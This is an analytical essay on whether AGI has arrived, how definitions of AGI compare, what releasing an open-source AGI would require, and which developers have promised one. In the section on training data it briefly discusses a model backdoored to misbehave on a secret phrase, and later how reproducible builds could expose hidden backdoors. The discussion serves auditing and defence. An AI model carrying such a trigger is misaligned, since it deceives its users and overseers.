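In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They argue that people set conditions for machines that they would never set for one another. Nobody is good at everything, and a person can be generally intelligent while making foolish mistakes, learning slowly or being unable to move. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do across many subjects, and the authors argue that the best language models meet the same standard.

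Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives a reason to expect this breadth. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He suggests to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, language is separable from some other abilities, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate these abilities so cleanly, and that they can use other programs where they are weak.

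The case that AGI has arrived has grown stronger since February. The leading models can now also operate a computer through its screen and learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. An advocate can fairly ask which ordinary mental ability is still missing, and why a machine that proves famous theorems should need it to count as AGI.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reaches the same verdict for different reasons. It published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, whereas most people who say yes or no did not publish theirs in advance. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Astra wrote its own programs while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, so Forrester counts tool-building as achieved. It considers learning barely achieved and collaboration the weakest of the three. It concludes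 that Astra is a "competent AGI", the first of its four stages.

But Forrester's first stage only requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". It is odd to call such a system general, and many people would call it a good assistant. Forrester could give a firm yes partly because it set a low threshold.

### The case for no

Long-term learning is the most serious gap. Forrester itself says that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. An employee with the same limitation would have an excellent education but start each day with no memory of the job. Notes would help, but much of what a worker learns in a year is hard to write down.

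Someone who thinks AGI is here can reply that amnesia doesn't take away general intelligence. A patient who can't form new memories may still reason, joke and play chess, and nobody would call that person's intelligence narrow. That seems right, but the same patient couldn't do most jobs and wouldn't match a well-educated adult across a full set of mental tests. Much of the dispute is about whether "general intelligence" means being able to think about almost anything, as the patient can, or being able to take on almost any role.

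Reliability over long tasks is the other main gap. In spring 2026 Todd rejected the claim that models were already AGI, and one of his counterexamples was running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat it. He also noted that the best models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game, which takes days but is far simpler than most office jobs. His claim that models often failed at simple web navigation has dated, since using a computer is now one of Astra's main strengths. Still, Astra failed more than half the tasks on AutomationBench.

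Some people say that AI models are already intelligent enough for AGI and only need better software around them. Todd replies that some gaps look like gaps in ability, and that if the software doesn't exist yet, neither does the AGI. His second point is hard to answer if the claim is that AGI has already arrived, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast of AGI, because people can sometimes write better software of this kind in weeks, as the ARC-AGI-3 adapters showed.

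Two AI pioneers are unconvinced for other reasons. Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is less damaging than it sounds, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher and a machine that could do everything he can do would easily be an AGI. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. That is a reasonable ideal of efficient learning, but well above the human level.

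### An audit of the definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks what a definition would need if an institution had to use it to rule on a claim that AGI had arrived. His framework, DAF-AGI, sorts definitions into five families by what they count as the achievement: performance on tasks, economic substitution for workers, a place on a scale of capabilities, a profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning. A sixth position is that no threshold should be set, because the choice always depends on values.

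He gives each family low, partial or high marks on five criteria:

- **A usable test.** Could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Generality.** Does the definition require breadth, or can a claimant choose favourable tasks?
- **Autonomy.** Does it state whether a system must act on its own? Either answer earns a high mark, and silence earns a low one.
- **Comparison.** Does it say which humans, or what other standard, the system must match?
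- **Stability.** Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years, even after revisions?

He then applied the definitions to a claim he had worded himself, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
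| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Scale of capabilities | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Mental profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Only task performance could certify the claim, and it received the lowest marks. Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to a mismatch. The claim borrows its benchmark of a well-educated adult from the psychologists' definition, which requires that adult's whole range of abilities, but it counts only the tasks on which the machine wins. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the claim is true or false until someone specifies the tasks, the comparison group and the procedure.

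The result depends more on Aguilera Briones's own judgment than the table shows. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and he says nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. The task-performance definition is also his own reconstruction, not one that an advocate proposed, and a version with a fixed list of tasks and a named comparison group would have scored higher. The mismatch remained when he grouped the definitions differently, but he designed both groupings.

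His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. The claim did not meet the efficient-learning standard because systems scored low on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but later systems have scored far higher. The rating on the capability scale, "Emerging," is the one Google DeepMind gave in 2023. The verdict based on a mental profile holds up best because it depends on long-term memory.

The most useful part of the framework is probably its audit of power, which Aguilera Briones keeps separate from the marks. The audit covers who wrote a definition, who gains from the result, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the definition. OpenAI wrote its charter and can revise it. Declaring AGI could help the company raise money, while a denial could help it avoid regulation, and the charter doesn't assign anyone to decide. ARC Prize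 is a nonprofit with public rules and published versions of its tests, but its own staff design the tasks. Huang's post does badly on every point, since he is a supplier with a stake in the answer and announced the result under a rule he hadn't stated.

Aguilera Briones also applies the audit to himself. He argues that countries that import their AI and their definitions of it need to be able to examine and refuse those definitions, and he admits that his career would benefit if they agreed with him. Such an interest doesn't make an argument wrong, whether it is his career or Huang's stake in Nvidia.

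### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the leading models of early December 2026. Where nobody has published a rating, the verdict is an inference from the evidence so far.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, for several years | Language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| Turing's imitation game | Yes, in short conversations | Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human |
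| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes | Astra meets a low threshold published in advance |
| Google DeepMind's Level 1, "Emerging" | Yes | The models of 2023 already did |
| Google DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent" | Plausible | No agreed list of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Nobody has measured the share of valuable work that models do better |
| Creating a $1 billion company (Huang, March 2026) | Not shown | No known case of a model doing so |
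| A well-educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | Weak long-term memory; the last published score was GPT-5's 57% |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The evidence covers small games |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not yet | Perhaps two to five |
| Expert-level replacement in nearly all non-physical work (METR) | Almost certainly not | Too unreliable on long, unsupervised projects |
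| The coffee test | Not shown | Requires a capable robot |
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | No | No such change in economic growth |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict possible | The measure has no threshold and nobody can compute it |

Most of the yes verdicts come from definitions that require breadth or conversation, while definitions that require memory, reliability or economic effects mostly give a no. No experiment could show which row's definition of AGI is the right one, but better evidence could settle the verdicts in several of the middle rows. An agreed list of tasks and a few months of testing would probably show whether Astra is at Level 2, and someone could run Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on it now.

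### Is the concept empty or only vague?

One could respond to such a table by saying that AGI means nothing. Sam Altman recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and Siegler thinks Brockman was using it as a marketing term. The verdicts depend on who is speaking, and companies have used the word however it suited them.

But people who disagree about Astra agree about many other systems. None of them thinks Deep Blue was an AGI, and nearly all would accept as AGI a machine that could learn any job, remember its experience, work unsupervised for months and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They wouldn't agree on these cases if the term were meaningless. "AGI" is more like "adult", which clearly applies to a 40-year-old and not to a 4-year-old, although countries disagree about 17-year-olds.

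Aguilera Briones takes a middle position. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy, which combine description with praise. People who care about such concepts keep arguing over them even when they agree on all the facts. This explains why the argument about Astra hasn't ended, but not why debate about AGI was so much quieter in 2015, when people already valued different abilities.

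The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the pursuit of AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. From far away, every address there lies in the same direction, and a driver has to choose between San Francisco and San Jose only when the car gets close. On this view, the old definitions of AGI weren't defective. The differences between them had no practical effect in 2015, when no machine came near meeting any of them, but they matter now.

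The analogy holds only if the definitions are close together compared with the distance already travelled, and the same road leads to most of them. Krakauer's data provide decent evidence for a shared road. From 2019 to 2025, language models that were better at one benchmark were usually better at the others too, so developers could make progress towards several definitions without choosing among them. The coffee test is an exception, since progress in language didn't bring a comparable improvement in robots. Long-term memory may be another exception.

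It is less clear that the definitions are close together. By Agüera y Arcas's definition AGI arrived years ago, and by METR's it may still be years away. Expert forecasts suggest an even wider spread. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two conditions sound nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. Some of that gap could be the time that adoption takes, and some probably reflects how people respond to different wording. Either way, the answer to "when will we have AGI?" depends heavily on what the question specifies.

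Irving's reading is still the better of the two, though definitions of AGI differ more than they seemed to when it was further away. A vague goal was good enough for choosing research that would make machines more general, but announcing success requires a more precise one, since the leading models now meet some definitions and fail others.

The sharper definition can vary with who is using it. A government that wants early warning of dangerous systems may prefer a low threshold and accept some false alarms. A court or a contract needs a rule both sides can apply, and a forecaster needs something people can measure year after year. A developer that promises to release an AGI can begin work before choosing a definition, but it can't honestly claim to have kept the promise until it says which definition it meant.

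## What would have to be released for an AGI to be open source?

Anyone who promises to release an AGI has to decide which parts to release. A foundation model has no single equivalent of source code. An AGI, meaning here any system with broad ability at or above the human level, may depend on more parts than today's models do.

### Why a model has no source code

A programmer writes source code in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary file that a computer runs. Anyone with the source can change a line and compile it again. If the same source always compiles to the same binary, they can also check that a binary from someone else came from that source. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that free-software licences have always relied on this match between source and binary.

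Several things jointly determine a model's weights, so no single file matches them in this way. Hatta lists the training code, the data, settings such as the size of each adjustment, the random numbers drawn during training, the supporting software and the hardware. Someone who has only one of these can't rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the training the developer described.

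Hardware matters because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Different chips divide the work differently, so they may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can build up over a long training run.

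### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the "preferred form to make modifications", a phrase adapted from OSI's software definition, where it refers to source code. For a machine-learning system it has three parts:

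- **Code:** everything used to process the data and to train and run the system, under a licence OSI approves.
- **Parameters:** the weights and similar settings, under terms OSI approves.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The definition accepts a description of the training data, called data information, in place of the data itself. The developer must describe all the data, including any that can't be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. They must also list the data that others can get, whether free or for a fee, and say where to get it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which explains the definition, is stricter than the definition's wording because it also requires all training data that can legally be shared.

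While OSI was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible terms. OSI stresses that these were trials of the definition and not certifications. It doesn't plan to review individual systems, so if a company announced an open-source AGI, OSI would not rule on whether the label was right.

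### The dispute over training data

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected as soon as the definition came out. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he argues that the public must be able to reproduce the process that made a system, and that data information isn't enough to do this. He reports that OSI refused to require more because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He thinks OSI should have published recommendations instead, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade. He is not certain that every training set has to be public and freely licensed, though he considers that the ideal.

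OSI's reason for compromising, as Kühn reports it, seems overstated. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pythia models as having fully open data, so at least one family of models might have met a requirement to publish the training set. A rule that every document must carry a free licence would be much harder to meet, because developers don't own most of the text they train on.

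The volunteers who produce Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, were divided over whether a model can be free software without its training data. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), that a model released without its original training data or program should not count as free software, whatever its licence. The proposal would have kept such models out of Debian's main archive. Eight other developers seconded it, while a rival draft stated that training data is not source code. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May because Debian's developers weren't ready to vote.

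Zhou also challenged the view that weights are the preferred form for modification. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it receives a secret phrase. If weights are the preferred form, a developer should be able to repair the model by editing them. But nobody can find such a fault by reading billions of numbers, whereas a search of the training data might turn up the examples that caused it.

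OSI replies that training data is not source code, because people don't program a model the way they program the Linux kernel. Its volunteers judged that the code for training and data processing matters more for modifying a system than the data itself. OSI also wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where sharing the data may be illegal. A hospital could use a detailed description of the original data to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. OSI argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while closed models could be trained on everything.

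The form a developer prefers depends on the change they want to make. To teach a model a new task or a different tone, they would usually continue training from the existing weights, as OSI's argument suggests. To remove a source, trace a backdoor or find out whether a test question was in the training set, they need the data. Checking for test questions is especially important for AGI, because some definitions require a machine to cope with unfamiliar tasks. A description of the training data isn't enough for this check, because developers can't search it for a particular question.

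The requirement may still change. According to Joomla Community Magazine, OSI's roadmap included an updated definition by the fourth quarter of 2026. In November, OSI reported holding the first of a series of meetings about its future. Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December.

### Grades of openness

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades a release instead of passing or failing it. It divides a model's development into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, and each higher class includes everything in the one below.

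| Class | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III: Open Model | The architecture, final weights and basic documentation |
| II: Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model |
| I: Open Science | Also the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. OSI's definition falls between Open Tooling and Open Science because it requires a full account of the data and the code that processed it, but not necessarily the raw data.

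Mark Surman of Mozilla also favours treating openness as a gradient. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, he describes a framework that rates components such as data, code, weights and documentation separately and deliberately sets no correct level of openness. Separate ratings are more informative than a single label for comparing models. But a promise to release an open AGI still needs a minimum standard for what counts as open, which a gradient does not provide.

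### What developers release now

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for. However, the ten points it prints as "the OSI definition" come from OSI's older definition of open-source software. They cover matters such as free redistribution and equal treatment of all fields of work, but not training data, so the finding makes sense only as a judgment about the data requirement in OSI's 2024 AI definition.

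The distinction matters because a model with secret data and a permissive licence could satisfy most of the ten points. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not mean they meet the AI definition. In Mozilla's report, the company's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that a Swiss public consortium did release its model's data, along with the weights and training code.

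The table compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Olmo 3, from the American non-profit institute Ai2. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a challenger to the best frontier models. The table's components are similar to those the European Open Source AI Index uses to compare models. The index checks a base model's data separately from the data used to turn it into a finished assistant, because a developer could publish one and withhold the other.

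| Component | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | None known | Yes |
| Code for filtering and processing data | None known | Yes |
| Data for the base model | None known | Yes |
| Data for later training | None known | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None known | Yes |

A general description of the data would not make up for these gaps. Moonshot reported that it trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but a skilled person could not build an equivalent system from that total and those four broad categories.

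Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 or train it further. With Olmo 3, they can also search the training text, remove a source and train again, or examine what the model had learned halfway through training. Kimi K3 is much more capable than Olmo 3, and so closer to AGI, but outsiders know less about how it was made.

### What AGI adds

The ability that makes a system an AGI may come partly from its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. OSI's definition requires the code used to "run the system", which would seem to cover a harness, but it also applies to models and weights by themselves. A developer could therefore release a model that met the definition while withholding the software that made it an AGI. A sensible rule would require the downloadable system to be the same one that passed the test.

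This problem already exists for ordinary models. *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report* (Hogg, 2026) summarises Mozilla's view that the main contest is now over the harness. Tan and colleagues see a growing gap between available weights and usable systems. Programmers often use the strongest coding models through a company's own harness, such as Claude Code, because that is cheapest. A model released without its harness may still be usable with an open one, such as OpenCode or OpenHands, but it may not get the same score.

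A harness can also connect a model to outside services. Hatta points out that OSI's definition and the Model Openness Framework cover what each system discloses about itself but not the links between systems. Suppose an open AGI sends its hardest questions to a closed model. Every file in the release could be open, and the AGI would still lose much of its ability if the closed model's owner cut off access.

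Memory is harder to release than a harness. A system that learns on the job would remember its users' medical problems, business plans and passwords. If it stores these memories in a database, the developer can leave the database out, but the public copy then lacks what the system learned from experience. If it learns by changing its weights, the private information may be in the weights, and researchers have extracted training data from language models. OSI's rule for unshareable data lets a developer describe the data instead of releasing it, but there is no such exception for weights.

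A system that keeps learning has no final version to release. A developer could publish a snapshot, but the original would continue to change, and each downloaded copy would learn different things from different users. A year later, outsiders might know very little about the system the developer was running. The developer could release regular snapshots together with the learning code, though people would have to agree on how often.

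### Hatta's seven requirements

Hatta wants a guarantee that would last even if a system rewrote itself. He models it on copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its source on the same terms. AI has made copyleft easier to evade by reducing the work needed to rewrite software. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects how text is encoded, announced a new version he had written with a coding agent in about five working days. He gave it a more permissive licence, and the library's original author objected. Whether the licence change was legal remains unresolved.

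Hatta therefore proposes a technical condition in place of the licence. Anyone should be able to rebuild the system from its declared inputs and get weights that are identical to the last bit, which programmers call a reproducible build. He defines AGI as a system that can recursively improve itself or replicate, which is different from human-level breadth. A machine could match a well-educated adult at everything without changing its own code, and the requirements about self-modification would then barely apply to it.

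The last column of the table is an estimate for late 2026.

| Requirement | What it demands | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Complete inputs | The exact data, code, settings and starting weights, with a record of software and hardware | Yes, if the developer may share the data |
| R2: Deterministic training | The same inputs give the same weights, or weights within a stated tolerance | For smaller models on fixed hardware |
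| R3: Verified software and hardware | Specified chips and software versions, or software that removes the differences between them | Partly, since old chips become hard to obtain |
| R4: Independent checks | Outside bodies rebuild or rerun models and publish the results | For small models |
| R5: Log of self-modification | A signed, permanent record of every change a system makes to itself | Largely, but hard to prove complete |
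| R6: Recursive verifiability | Every such change keeps the system reproducible and open to audit | No |
| R7: Affordability | Demands that match a model's size and cost | For small models |

Hatta regards R1 to R5 as engineering problems, R6 as a research target and R7 as a limit on how far anyone can impose the rest. The evidence on determinism is encouraging. He cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can give different answers to the same prompt because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which numbers are added. When the company fixed the order, 1,000 runs of a model with eight billion weights gave identical outputs. This reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later lowered the overhead to about 34%. These results fall short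 of rebuilding a frontier model from scratch.

Repeating a frontier training run would also be expensive. A run of $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, on chips that each managed $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. Hatta would allow checkers to rebuild only a sample of the run. If the developer saved it in 1,000 segments, rebuilding 100 at random would cost about $14 million. The checkers would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered segment if the developer had tampered with ten, but only a 10% chance if the developer had tampered with one.

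Cryptographic signatures on R5's log can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the system or its owner recorded every change.

R6 is the hardest requirement to satisfy. If a system replaces its training program with a faster one that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, the next version may be more capable, but nobody can rebuild it exactly. R6 would forbid that change and require every later version to follow the same rule. Rice's theorem rules out a program that could vet every possible change, but a system could be restricted to changes that come with a proof that they comply. Hatta doesn't think any proposed AGI architecture has been shown to satisfy R6.

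A system probably doesn't have to meet this standard to be open source. OSI notes that its software definition never required reproducible builds, and people have shared and modified open-source programs for decades without them. Exact rebuilding is more useful for verifying what went into a model. If a rebuilt model matches the published weights bit for bit, the developer added nothing beyond the declared inputs. An approximate match could still hide a small backdoor. Even an exact match doesn't show that the declared data is harmless, so someone still has to examine it.

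### Open in form, closed in practice

A release could meet all these conditions and still be of little use to most people. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) examines 98 concepts of openness from many disciplines and finds that people define openness by properties, by the actions it allows, or by its desired effects. For an AI release, the licence and published files are properties, running or modifying the model is an action, and independence from its developer is an effect.

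Releasing a model with open properties does not guarantee that people can act on them, or that their actions will have the intended effects. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, call these gaps "failures of openness". In one of their examples, a model's licence allows anyone to modify it, but the model needs more computing power than most people can get. They also imagine a language model for a minority dialect, released with its weights, code and data so that the community can adapt it. The community may not know that it can change the model, or may lack the money and staff to maintain it, and would then continue to depend on the organisation that released it.

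An AGI could fail in the same way on a larger scale. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it would require at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, and running it would require more. A large company could afford that, but most schools and households could not. Hardly anyone could retrain the model from scratch, even with its full training set.

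People who can't run the model themselves would still benefit from the release. Several companies could host the same weights and compete on price, and a customer who disliked one host's rules could move to another. A university could examine the model for people who couldn't do so themselves. These benefits depend on having enough independent hosts. If only two firms had the necessary chips, they could charge high prices, refuse customers or record everything users typed, even though anyone could legally download the weights.

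Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund public computing for running and adapting open models as well as for training them. OSI's definition requires developers to let everyone run and modify a system, but not to arrange the computing needed to do so. The cost of that computing depends on the system's size, chip prices and export controls, and a developer can control only the system's size.

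## Who has set out to build an open AGI, and what have they promised?

OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and several much smaller projects have each at some point combined the aim of building general intelligence with a commitment to openness. Outsiders could hold a project to this promise only if they knew what it means by AGI, which parts it will release and by when, and how to tell whether it has succeeded. None of the projects has provided all of this information.

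### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) imagined AI that might one day "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which is close to many later definitions of AGI. Its commitments to openness were weaker than its name suggests. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world, but the founders did not promise to release a human-level AI.

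They went further in legal documents. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, quotes a founding commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". In OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the sentence ends with "when applicable", which leaves a lot to the directors' judgement. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI made a firmer commitment to the US tax authorities in 2016, saying it would share the software it developed "under open source software licenses". Read literally, that would include an AGI, but OpenAI gave no date and could have kept to those words by publishing its training code and withholding the weights.

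In private, the founders had already discussed becoming less open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman about a blog post on the dangers of open-sourcing everything. He thought it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes another part of the email, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term.

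OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk first sued, and concluded that he had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email is good evidence of what Musk accepted in early 2016, but not of what other donors believed, or what the researchers whom openness was meant to attract believed. At least one well-informed outsider, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, had taken the openness seriously. In March 2018 he wrote to colleagues that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort in order to build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

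OpenAI then retreated from openness in stages. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. FindLaw's copy of the ruling describes a 2019 agreement that gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. In 2022 OpenAI removed the open-source wording from its certificate. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, it did so to avoid speeding up competitors.

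Competition could also be a reason to release a model. Willison (2026) quotes an email of October 2022 in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do so before Stability or another company did, to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but it has withheld the weights of its flagship models from GPT-3 onward. A company could keep releasing models that are no longer the best indefinitely without producing an open AGI, unless the threshold for AGI is low enough for an older model to meet.

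### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, claiming among other things that they had breached a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his gifts required OpenAI to be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had given the money for its general purposes, which would not create a trust.

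Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that the evidence on whether Musk had attached those terms was in dispute, and sent the case to trial. She rejected the argument that a donor's terms must add something to the organisation's existing mission. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital already does medical research, and she thought a gift to an open-source nonprofit on condition that it stay open-source could do so too. On her reading of California law, a donor could in principle enforce a promise of openness. People who merely used OpenAI's software or admired its mission could not, because the law allows only public officials, trustees, donors and others with a special interest in the trust to bring such suits.

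At the trial, openness got less attention than money and control. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman and Brockman of failing to open-source OpenAI's technology as its founding charter required. According to Michigan Public (2026), he argued that the company had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that the donations were unconditional, and Musk's former chief of staff testified that he had never heard of any conditions. Eddy also asked why Musk had founded xAI, his own AI company, as a for-profit if he believed that only an open-source nonprofit should pursue AGI. That is a fair question about Musk's sincerity, but it is irrelevant to what OpenAI had promised.

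The jury did not decide any of this. The verdict form, as Chakraborty describes it in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, covered three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged aiding of the breach. On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jurors found that Musk had brought the first two claims too late and, under the form's instructions, skipped the remaining questions. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that they answered two of the eight questions, yet it summarises the verdict as a finding that OpenAI did not breach the trust. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

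No court has decided whether OpenAI made a binding promise to be open, or whether it broke one. Musk has announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Even if the appeal leads to a new trial, that trial might not settle what OpenAI should have released, because a jury could find a breach based on the for-profit structure alone.

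### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made the clearest current statement by the head of a leading AI company of the goal of building an open AGI. The company had always relied on money from his hedge fund, but in 2026 it first sought outside investors. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* relays a Bloomberg report that Liang told investors DeepSeek would pursue AGI as a primary goal and keep releasing open-source models, rather than prioritise short-term commercialisation. In July, a Reuters report in The Standard, citing the Chinese state-owned outlet Yicai, said Liang had told investors much the same. It added that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open-source, which is weaker than a promise.

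Yicai relied on a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. An unofficial transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, also circulated online. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business, published selected answers in English and warned that its translation might contain errors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. That suggests the transcript is broadly genuine, though not necessarily accurate in every sentence. Bloomberg's report came out before the leak, so it independently supports the two main points, putting AGI first and releasing open models. The details that follow depend on the transcript.

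Liang does not define AGI in it. He says AGI consists of many things, and that continual learning is what AI lacks today. He wants to solve that first because a model that could do it would speed up DeepSeek's research, after which general intelligence would follow easily. He also admits that nobody has found a method that really works. For now DeepSeek is improving its models much more laboriously, with half of its core researchers working on labelling data.

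Liang said the arrival of AGI "has no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI can speed up AI research. For example, if a new version takes 12 months to build and each version cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth, the following versions would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. Progress would accelerate, but no single version would mark the arrival of AGI.

If Liang is right, DeepSeek may never face a single decision about whether to release AGI. Its promise is then to release its best model each time, and outsiders can already partly check whether it does. But Liang also says the first purpose of DeepSeek's models is to be useful to DeepSeek. A company whose internal model is speeding up its research could keep releasing good models while holding back the most important one, and outsiders might not know it existed.

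Liang came closest to giving a test of success when he answered a question about robots. He expects DeepSeek to move into physical AI eventually, because people need help with food, clothing and transport more than they need a computer. He hopes AGI without a body can "iterate the next version of the model", and AGI with a body can build the next robot. One could test the first ability by giving a model DeepSeek's code, data and chips and checking whether it produced a better successor without help. Liang says AI is already very useful for this work but only in tandem with people, so by his own account DeepSeek had not passed this test.

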